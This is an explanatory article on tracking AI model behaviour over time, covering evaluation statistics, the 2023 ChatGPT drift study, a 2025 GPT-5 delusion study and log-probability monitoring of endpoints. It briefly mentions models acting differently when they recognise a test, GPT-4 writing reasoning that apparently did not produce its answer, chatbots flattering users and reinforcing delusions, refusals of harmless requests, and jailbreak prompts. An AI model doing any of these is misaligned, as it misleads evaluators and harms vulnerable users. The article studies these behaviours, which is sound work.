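# Evaluating AI systems over time, and how well early measurements predict later behaviour

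## What a single test leaves open, and how repeated testing works

An evaluation of an AI system is a structured test. Someone runs the system on a chosen set of tasks, scores the results and reports a number, such as the share of mathematics problems it solved or the share of dangerous requests it refused. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that write text by predicting it a fragment at a time. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. A developer usually evaluates a model shortly before release and publishes the scores. Customers then use the model for months, and tend to assume the scores describe whichever version they are using at the time.

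In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a 2026 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use, and a model given the same input twice may do different things. Few people would disagree that evaluators therefore have to go on testing after release, but it is much less clear how far an early result predicts a later one. The answer depends partly on what the early test measured.

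### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do when prompted and equipped well enough to show it. A propensity is how often a system does something under given conditions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that has the capability to tell somebody how to build a biological weapon but refrains because it lacks the propensity.

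A low score means different things for a capability and a propensity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully showing it). A model that fails a capability test may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it a poor prompt and no calculator. Trying to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and a result from weak elicitation is best read as a lower bound on that ability. A propensity is the rate of a behaviour under certain conditions, with no hidden maximum to find. The rate will be different under other conditions, and both rates are equally valid.

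Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the contrast into mathematics. For capability they take a standard curve from educational testing,

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1 and passes one half where ability equals difficulty. More ability never hurts. For propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a hill: success is likely only inside a band. Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a 50% chance and 500 dollars with a 1% chance. The expected values are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so a very cautious model and a reckless one both choose badly, for opposite reasons.

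Repeated testing can miss a shift in propensity if it tracks only the average score, because the shift can raise the score on one task and lower it on another. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that measurements of capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either alone. But they tested this on models they had pushed towards tendencies such as preferring red to blue, which is quite different from predicting how a model will behave in ordinary use.

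The rising curve is also the basis for the time horizon, a measure researchers use to follow progress from model to model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, fit a curve of success against task length, and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model fails half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. It does not mean that the model can run for two hours, or that it succeeds at everything shorter. The same model's horizon at 80% success will be shorter.

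### What can change after the test

A model's weights can change after it is tested. Businesses often train a model further on their own material, which is called fine-tuning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) lists fine-tuning among the reasons a model that passes its safety tests on release day may not be the same model a month later. Providers also update models without renaming them. A program reaches a hosted model through an endpoint, the address and model name through which the provider serves it. Some providers also offer snapshots, dated versions that they say they will not replace under the same name. Anyone who calls the undated name gets whichever version the provider is currently serving, as ChatGPT users did between March and June 2023.

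A model's scores can change a lot from one release to the next. *The Moving Target* (2026) covers eight such steps in four families of open models. The standard deviation of the change per step was about 13 percentage points on its fairness tests, 12 on a test of truthfulness and between 7 and 8 on its safety tests. Eight steps is a small sample, and the paper offers these figures only as description. Still, they support its modest recommendation that developers record the evaluation date and a hash of the model file (a short code that changes if the file does) beside each score.

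The provider can also change the serving software without changing the weights, for example by adding a content filter or a hidden instruction, or by switching to a numerical format that takes less compute. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes this from replacing the model itself, and notes that an auditor cannot see the difference, because the name stays the same and nothing in the response shows a change. The customer's side has the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and code that turn a model into a working product or agent. A company can rewrite its harness every week without touching the model.

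The way people use a system can also change after it is tested. Hospitals adopt new coding systems and documentation rules, and *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) gives these as reasons to revalidate clinical language software regularly, even if nobody has edited the code. Runs also get longer. A test may last ten minutes and include barely any of the agent's own earlier output, but an agent that works for three days spends most of that time reading such output.

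Two of the possible changes are on the evaluators' side. Testers get better at elicitation, and a better prompt or tool makes the same weights score higher a year later. The test itself can also age, as questions leak into training data and the facts behind the answers go out of date. Aging need not do much harm. *Still Fresh?* (2026) rechecked a set of programming questions against a later copy of the documentation and found that 202 of 203 still had supporting documents and that the ranking of the systems had hardly changed.

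Human judges' standards can also change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1%. The share rose over time for individual voters and also in newcomers' first recorded votes. The data doesn't include prompt text, so harder questions may explain part of the rise, although it persisted after controlling for difficulty labels and language. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat through 2024. Tracking only the "both bad" votes would therefore have suggested that the models were getting worse when they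 had not changed.

Here, drift means a change over time in a system's measured behaviour that is larger than the measurement noise. Detecting it therefore requires an estimate of that noise, and explaining it requires a way to hold the other items on this list fixed.

### The same 500 questions, twice

Suppose that a model answers 420 of 500 questions correctly in January, or 84%, and 400 in June, or 80%. Has it got worse?

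If the evaluator has only the two totals, or used different questions each time, she must treat the results as independent samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. Each score has its own uncertainty, and the uncertainty of the difference combines both:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{500} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{500}} \approx 0.024.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4.8 points. The fall of 4 points is within that margin, but the model may still have changed, because the data are consistent with anything from a rise of just under 1 point to a fall of nearly 9. Kaplan argues that a finding of "no change" should always include a range like this, because without one readers can't tell a stable model from an insensitive test.

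Now suppose that the questions were the same both times and that the evaluator kept the individual answers. The model got 370 questions right on both dates and 50 wrong on both. Another 50 went from right to wrong, and 30 went from wrong to right. Count each loss as −1, each gain as +1 and everything else as 0. The average is −0.04, the same 4-point fall, but the variance is now 80/500 minus 0.04 squared, or about 0.158, and the standard error is

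$$\sqrt{0.158/500} \approx 0.018.$$

The margin of error shrinks to about 3.5 points, which is smaller than the fall in the score. The only change is that the evaluator no longer counts question difficulty as a source of uncertainty, which is fair because both tests used the same questions.

How much this helps depends on the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and a typical pair of models scoring around 50%. With independent samples, the two scores must differ by 11 points before the difference counts as reliable. Matching the questions lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

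Averaging helps because language models are partly random. The same question can get a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran a small test of two models and saw their text vary even with the randomness setting at zero. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from hopeless to trivial, taking two answers per question cuts the variance of the score by a third and taking four cuts it by half. In that example, no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

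Whether that remainder matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the institute's statistical guidance, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Asking each of these 500 questions a hundred times can make the margin very small for accuracy on those questions, but not for a claim that the model has become worse at mathematics, which also covers questions outside the benchmark.

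### Why an unchanged system needs testing twice

The 3.5-point margin covers only luck on individual answers. The formula treats each question as a separate draw, so it misses anything that shifts many answers in a run together, such as a different order of questions, an overloaded server that cuts answers short, or a new version of the model that does the grading. Running the unchanged system several times, on different days, shows how much the total score varies when the system stays the same. This variation is the test-retest noise. If two January runs often differ by 4 points, a 4-point fall in June is not evidence that the system has changed. Kaplan includes this check in his method as a "null test", in which two independent samples of one model should show no difference.

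*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) shows that repeating a test on the same day can miss some of the noise in the results. Vasilyev gave the same items to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days, in fresh chats. On 40 items scored from −5 to +5, two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points for four of the configurations and 0.55 for the fifth. Answers from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because the order of the items changed from day to day but was the same for both runs on a given day. Over the next 24 days the gap grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except in one chatbot whose service had changed. An evaluator who estimated noise only from same-day runs would probably have mistaken much of the effect of item order for drift in the models.

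### Designs, and what each can show

The simplest design is to put the same questions to the same system on two dates, and few designs are better at detecting a change. If the evaluator has kept the questions, harness and grading fixed, a difference larger than the noise must come from the provider's side. The comparison does not show whether the weights or the serving software changed, or on which day. Repeating a test also does not reveal behaviour that the test cannot detect. Some models recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well on anything resembling a test may give the same good result in January and in June, however it behaves with its users.

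Continuous monitoring can show when a system's behaviour changed. Vasilyev's daily series let him match three shifts in the answers to particular changes in the services that left little or no trace in what users saw. Two of the shifts affected only five or six days each, so readings on days 1 and 30 would have missed both. The third lasted to the end of the month, so those two readings would have detected it but not dated it. Monitoring real use, rather than sending the same test questions every day, also covers inputs that no tester thought of. However, these inputs vary, so a rise in failures may only mean that people have started asking harder questions. Real use also often lacks an answer key. Rao and colleagues list missing reference answers among the barriers that practitioners reported, along with the cost of tracking a system for long enough to see slow effects.

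Test questions become less useful over time, so an evaluator may want new ones. To compare results from two different tests, she needs some questions that appear in both. For example, each test might have 500 questions, 100 of them shared. If a model scores 84% on the shared questions both times, but its score on the other questions falls from 84% on the first test to 78% on the second, the new questions are probably harder and the model has probably not changed. This inference fails if the shared questions have leaked, because a model that has memorised them will keep its score on them even if it gets worse on other questions.

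Chen and colleagues used a similar method, with models in place of questions. Voters grew harsher toward 17 of the 18 fixed models they judged often. The researchers could therefore estimate each month's harshness from the votes on other models and subtract it, which reduced the average upward trend in "both are bad" verdicts from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This correction only removes drift that the models share, so it would not have helped if voters had turned against one model's style in particular.

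The remaining designs test predictions. In a backtest, the researcher gives a forecasting method only the data available up to some past date and compares its output with what happened next. This is quick and can cover many past cases at once. Its weakness is that the researcher already knows the outcomes. She may try six methods and report the one that fits, without dishonesty, because the other five looked wrong to her.

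An outcome-blinded forecast closes that gap because the forecasters fix their prediction before they see the outcome. The outcome may already exist, as long as they have not seen it. They also need to decide in advance how they will measure it, since a vague prediction about "more deceptive behaviour" leaves room for generous scoring. This method takes time and usually yields few cases, because each new model counts as one test, however many behaviours the forecasters predict for it.

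### How to score a forecast

The crudest way to score a forecast is to check whether the rate went up or down as predicted. A forecaster can score well on this by accident. If nine out of ten behaviours become rarer in a new model, a forecaster who always predicts a fall will be right 90% of the time.

The size of a forecast's error is better measured by division than by subtraction, because rates of misbehaviour range from common to almost never. An error of one percentage point is trivial at 40% but enormous at 0.1%. The multiplicative error is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 2% and an outcome of 6% score 3, as do a forecast of 6% and an outcome of 2%. A perfect forecast scores 1. The error can't be calculated when a test records no cases, because that would mean dividing by zero.

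Correlation is a popular measure of how well forecasts line up with outcomes across a set of behaviours, with 1 as a perfect fit, but it can mislead badly. Here are invented rates for an old model and its successor.

| Behaviour | Old model | Forecast for new model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a user's mistake | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| Invents a reference | 2% | 1.5% | 3% |
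| Claims a check it never ran | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Deletes a file without permission | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.1% |

The forecast gets the direction of change wrong in all five rows, yet its correlation with the outcome, on a logarithmic scale, is 0.98. Agreeing with a user's mistake is common in both models and deleting files is rare in both, so any forecast that ranks the behaviours in this order will correlate well with the outcome, even if it uses no information about the new model.

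The remedy is to compare the forecast with a no-change baseline, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one measured. In the table, copying the old model's rates gives a correlation of 0.99 and a median multiplicative error of 1.6, so the baseline is more accurate than the forecast, which has a median error of 2.0. The failure is even clearer when predicted changes are correlated with actual changes, instead of predicted rates with actual rates, because the forecast's correlation drops from 0.98 to −0.96.

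## ChatGPT asked the same questions months apart

For a chatbot, the no-change baseline is the forecast that it will answer in June as it did in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI was serving dated snapshots of both models from March and June 2023, so the researchers could put the same questions to each version. Both models and their scores are long out of date, but the argument over what the scores meant is still useful because the same mistakes are easy to make with newer models.

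The first version of the paper, from July 2023, covered four tasks. The revision of October 2023 covers eight:

| Task | What the score counts | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | Correct answers | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500 questions) | Correct answers | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
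| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Direct answers | 97.6% to 22.1% | Up 2 points |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia passages | Exact matches | 1.2% to 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
| Programming problems (50) | Programs accepted as written | 52.0% to 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% to 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact matches | Up 2 points | Up 2 points |

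GPT-4's March scores predicted its June scores almost exactly on some tasks and very badly on others. The multiplicative error was 1.05 on the medical exam, 4.4 on the opinion survey and more than 30 on the Wikipedia questions. The researchers chose the tasks to show that large changes happen on simple tasks, not to be representative, so the table is poor evidence of how common such changes are. *ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) repeated questions from 21 standard benchmarks over the same period, and Chen and colleagues say most of the shifts it reported were below 5%.

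Some of the differences between March and June must be chance, because Chen and colleagues set the models' randomness low but not to zero. On the opinion survey, they ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, so GPT-3.5's stated opinions had clearly shifted. The paper doesn't report how much answers varied between repeat runs on the other tasks, which makes smaller changes there harder to interpret. On the medical exam, GPT-4 changed its answer to 12.2% of the questions and its accuracy fell by about 4 points, but some of those changed answers may be due to chance.

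### A test with only one right answer

The first version of the paper contained the result that drew the most attention. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and reported that its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many users already believed that GPT-4 had been getting worse, and some suspected OpenAI of cutting its quality to save money. OpenAI denied it. The paper looked like proof, but Zaharia said that he and his co-authors were not suggesting deliberate degradation.

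The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. The correct answer was "yes" every time, so the test could not distinguish a model that checks for divisors from one that likes saying yes. Consider two guessers that never look at the number:

| Guesser | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
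| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A model that always guesses "prime" has no mathematical ability, and neither does one that always guesses "composite". If a provider replaced the first with the second, measured accuracy would fall from 100% to 0% on a test made up of primes and rise from 0% to 100% on a test made up of composites.

To check for this, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 500 composite numbers in the same range. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the two versions were "equally awful" at the task and differed only in their default guess.

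In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues kept 500 primes and added 500 composites chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. (A table in the same paper gives 49.6% for June. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing.) The revision confirms half of the objection, since the June version answered "composite" for nearly 99% of the numbers. It also shows that the March version did better than answering "prime" every time, which would have scored 50%.

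The March version may not have been doing much better than guessing. About two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A guesser that calls those numbers composite and everything else prime would get every prime right and about 67% of the composites, or 84% overall, which matches the March version's score. It would also get all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong, as the March version nearly did. A score of 84% on these questions is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes, though this doesn't prove that it was using the last digit.

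The written reasoning gives mixed evidence about whether GPT-4 worked out its March answers. Chen and colleagues read eight of them and found the logic mostly sound and the conclusion right in seven. Several answers in their appendix give a quotient for each division, and most of the quotients are correct. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that other answers listed the divisors to try and then skipped to the conclusion. In the March answer about 4323, GPT-4 divided by every prime up to 61 and wrote "with a remainder" each time, including for 3 and 11, which both divide 4323 exactly. The researchers treat this as an arithmetic slip, but it looks at least as much like GPT-4 was filling in the working for an answer it was going to give anyway.

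Even the direction of the change depends on the mix of questions. About one in nine numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. If the 500 primes were the same in both versions of the paper, GPT-4's March version got about 70% of the random composites right and its June version nearly all of them. The March version would then have scored about 73% on numbers drawn at random from that range and the June version about 89%, and the paper might have reported that GPT-4 had improved.

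Under any interpretation of the results, GPT-4 stopped writing out its reasoning between March and June. The prompt told the model to think step by step, a standard way of getting better answers from models of that period. The average reply was 638 characters long in March and 3.9 characters in June, enough for a yes or no in brackets. The instruction had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but it made almost no difference in June. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this loss of written reasoning. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite way, from tending to answer before reasoning in March to reasoning first by June.

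The results on the second mathematics task, which the researchers added in the revision, are harder to explain as guessing. The task was to count the happy numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1. The March version worked through the digits at length and scored 83.6%, but given the same prompt, the June version answered "one" most of the time and scored 35.2%. Without the prompt's instruction to reason, the March version scored only 27.0%.

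That is a large loss for someone who kept using the prompt, but it does not show that the June model had lost the ability. Its propensity to write out reasoning on request had fallen sharply, but measuring its capability would have taken more elicitation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a change in behaviour without a loss of capability is to be expected, because a model gets its capabilities from an expensive first round of training that the developer does not repeat, while cheaper fine-tuning keeps changing its behaviour. This seems right as a rule of thumb, although fine-tuning can also suppress a capability so thoroughly that the distinction makes little difference to the user.

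### Code that no longer ran

Chen and colleagues also tested programming, using 50 recent problems from the "easy" section of LeetCode, a website for practising programming. They sent each reply straight to the site's automatic judge, which accepted 52% of GPT-4's replies in March and 10% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the code might still be correct. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its programs. These marks make code display neatly in a chat window but are not valid Python, so the judge could reject a correct program because of them.

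For the revision, the researchers removed everything that wasn't code and resubmitted the programs. The March score stayed at 52%, and the June score rose to 70%. So the objection was right about the quality of the code. Whether GPT-4 had become better at programming is less certain, because the 18-point difference between March and June is within the margin of error, which is about 19 points for 50 problems if one treats the two scores as independent.

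Still, the fall to 10% measured a real change. The prompt asked for code only, and a company that fed the replies directly into another program would have seen most of them suddenly fail. The score on the Wikipedia task also depended on the software around the model, but there it rose. The software expected replies in a fixed format, which the March version of GPT-4 often ignored. In one example the model found the right answer, but the software returned an error. GPT-4's rise from 1.2% to 37.8% may therefore have had more to do with formatting than with finding facts.

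Strict scoring can exaggerate such changes too. Chen and colleagues also tested simple instructions separately, and GPT-4's compliance with a request to answer yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer, which would break some programs but which most readers wouldn't notice.

The changes in refusals are easier to interpret, because the researchers read and labelled those replies by hand. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions directly in June than in March. When the questions were placed inside a popular "jailbreak", a story designed to make the model ignore its rules, GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 78% in March to 31% in June, while GPT-3.5's went from 100% to 96%. A safety assessment from March would have overstated the risk in June for GPT-4 but been about right for GPT-3.5.

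### One GPT-5 endpoint in August and October

A later comparison found a reversal in behaviour with more serious consequences. In 2025, newspapers reported on people whose long conversations with chatbots had reinforced their delusions, in some cases ending in hospitalisation or suicide. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how ChatGPT responds to users who may be developing such delusions.

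The study used 14 opening messages. Five suggest mania or psychosis, such as one from a user who has slept for two hours and thinks the lifts in the building are responding to him. Five are about conspiracy theories, and four are more open-ended, including one on whether a chatbot feels anything when someone shuts it down. A second language model, Kimi K2, played the user. Its instructions were to be trusting and to let itself be led into delusional thinking, but not to start it. Each conversation ran until ChatGPT had replied 20 times.

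Graders looked for eight behaviours in every reply. The four negative ones were flattery, raising the emotional stakes, reinforcing a delusion and giving harmful advice. The four positive ones were pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject to something safer and suggesting outside help. Graders rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3 and could record several instances in one reply. A reply with two mild pieces of flattery and one strong reinforcement of a delusion would score 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 for negative behaviour. The published figures are averages per reply.

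Kirgis and colleagues compared their own results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the existing benchmark on which they had based their method. They used only the 14 prompts that the two tests shared. Both tests accessed the model through the same endpoint name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", and GPT-5 graded both. In August the endpoint's score for negative behaviour was roughly ten times its score for positive behaviour, but in October the positive score was larger by a similar factor.

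The direction of this reversal is more trustworthy than its size. Two research assistants also graded the October conversations, and their scores averaged 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative, a ratio of 2.6. No human graded the August conversations for this study. The two assistants agreed only moderately on the positive and negative totals, with a correlation of 0.52, and hardly at all on harmful advice, with a correlation of 0.09.

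Different people ran the two tests, so a difference in settings could have contributed to the reversal. The sample is 14 conversations on each date, and the 20 replies within a conversation are not independent of one another. Nobody ran the August test twice, so we have no direct estimate of the test-retest noise. The best evidence against a change in method as the cause is that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored about the same in August and October. If the method had caused the reversal, GPT-4o's scores would probably have moved at least somewhat too.

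The most likely explanation is that the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" pointed to a different model. OpenAI's documentation said it led to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI claimed that the update reduced replies that fell short of what it wanted by 65–80%. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the training covered recognising distress, calming conversations down and directing people to professional care, which are close to the behaviours that Kirgis and colleagues scored as positive. Kirgis and colleagues don't mention the update or give an exact date for their October tests, so they probably, but not certainly, tested the updated model. If so, the August result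 fairly described a model that OpenAI had since replaced.

### The endpoint and the website

Most people use ChatGPT through its website or app, and researchers mostly test it through an endpoint because a program can send thousands of questions that way. Kirgis and colleagues did both. For the website tests, research assistants copied each message by hand between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT, in temporary chats so that one conversation could not influence the next. With two models and two routes, this came to 56 conversations. The human graders' averages were:

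| Model and route | Negative behaviour | Positive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, endpoint | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, endpoint | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o showed 5.3 points more negative behaviour through the endpoint than on the website, which is larger than the margin of error of about 3.9. GPT-5 looked better through the endpoint, but the largest difference, 1.8 points in positive behaviour, is within its margin of about 2.0. An evaluator with only the endpoint would have reported that GPT-5 cut negative behaviour by a factor of 6.5, but the factor on the website was 3.3.

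The gap is surprising because OpenAI presented these endpoints as a way to test the models that ChatGPT uses. The website may add hidden instructions and filters. OpenAI had also announced that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a model that reasons for longer, so some of the better "GPT-4o" replies on the website may have come from another model. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of this switching through the endpoint.

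The averages also don't show when in a conversation a behaviour occurred. On the website, both models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth reply and less and less after that, while GPT-5 started at a low rate and did so most near the end. A test that stopped after five replies would have made GPT-4o look more careful than GPT-5.

There are no website conversations from August, so the August and October comparison can't show that ordinary users saw the same reversal. OpenAI did compare the August 15 and October 3 versions of the default model itself, but it used language models as graders and was assessing its own update.

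### What two dates can establish

The 2023 study used dated snapshots, so any difference between its two measurements that is larger than the noise can be attributed to the new version. The 2025 measurements show only that the ChatGPT service behaved differently.

Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions and GPT-3.5 answered more, although the same company was updating both. Two measurements of each model are too few to establish a trend, so predicting September's results from them would have been guesswork. To follow changes more closely, Tu and colleagues repeated their questions monthly and daily, and others have since monitored endpoints every hour.

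The two endpoints in the 2025 study also show how hard it is to tell from an early score how long it will stay accurate. In August, an evaluator could run the same test on GPT-4o and GPT-5 and get a set of results for each. Two months later, the GPT-4o results still held, but the GPT-5 results had reversed. Testing more conversations in August would have made both scores more precise without showing which would last. For that, the evaluator needed to know that OpenAI was about to update one of the models, and only OpenAI knew this. Endpoint names that stay the same when the model changes are still in use. OpenAI updated the model behind "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). Testing a dated snapshot avoids the problem for as long as the provider keeps it available. In 2023, according to Narayanan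 and Kapoor, OpenAI kept snapshots available for only a few months.

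## Unannounced changes in models served by providers

The GPT-5 endpoint whose behaviour reversed between August and October 2025 had an undated name. A dated snapshot should be safer, but only if the provider keeps it unchanged, which customers mostly have to take on trust. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored the public documentation of nine model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All nine offered dated or numbered names, but only five documented a name that pins one fixed version, and only two published a list showing which version each undated name currently pointed to. Most of the nine also published safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to match a reply from the endpoint to the evaluation of the model that produced it.

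Outsiders have to work out from a model's replies whether it has changed. The obvious way is to repeat a benchmark, but doing this often is expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost 5 dollars a day. Cheaper methods only check whether the replies still follow the same statistical pattern, without measuring their quality.

### One token an hour

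Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Some endpoints also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, known as log probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these to monitor endpoints. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The choice of letter isn't important, because fine-tuning or compressing a model usually alters all of its weights and so shifts the probabilities even for a prompt unrelated to the update.

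It isn't enough to check whether the numbers are identical, because they fluctuate even when nobody has touched the model. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of each batch slightly affects the arithmetic, as does the hardware. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages. They take a set of readings from each of two periods, average each token's log probability within each period, and calculate

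$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens seen and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token $i$. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.6 and −2.3 on Monday and −0.7, −1.4 and −2.9 on Tuesday, the differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and $S$ is about 0.33.

Whether 0.33 is large depends on how noisy the endpoint is. In the laboratory, the researchers judged this with a permutation test. They pooled the readings from both periods, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and counted how often the split gave an $S$ at least as large as the observed one.

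For live endpoints they used a running baseline instead. Each hour they calculated $S$ for two neighbouring blocks of 24 readings, roughly one day against the next. They kept the mean and standard deviation of $S$ over a window of 100 values, and flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that mean. On a quiet endpoint where $S$ averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, 12 standard deviations above the mean is 0.7, so $S$ must still exceed 1.0 to be flagged. On a noisier endpoint with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, $S$ must reach 1.6.

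This rule is strict, because an $S$ of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens have moved by a typical factor of 2.7. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, one small adjustment of the weights after one example conversation. The live rule would probably have missed a change that small. It could also miss a gradual shift over several weeks, because it only compares neighbouring days.

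### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. They tracked some endpoints for longer than others, so the last column of the table gives the fairest comparison.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Combined tracking time (years) | Changes per year of tracking |
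|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Endpoints averaged one suspected change every 14 months. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is partly because most of the monitored endpoints served such models, but those endpoints also changed more often. Azure, OpenAI and xAI together had 3 changes in 11.3 years of tracking, or about 0.3 a year, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about 1.1 a year. Hosts can compress open-weight models or change the serving software, so a customer who knows which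 weights the developer published still doesn't know exactly what the host is serving.

Without a list of true changes, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many changes the rule missed. The researchers asked some of the providers about the earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 also look like double counting, since they appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. The absence of alarms on OpenAI's 19 endpoints is good evidence against large sudden changes there, but not against small ones.

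The method also works only where the provider supports it. On OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token check impossible there.

### When the endpoint returns only text

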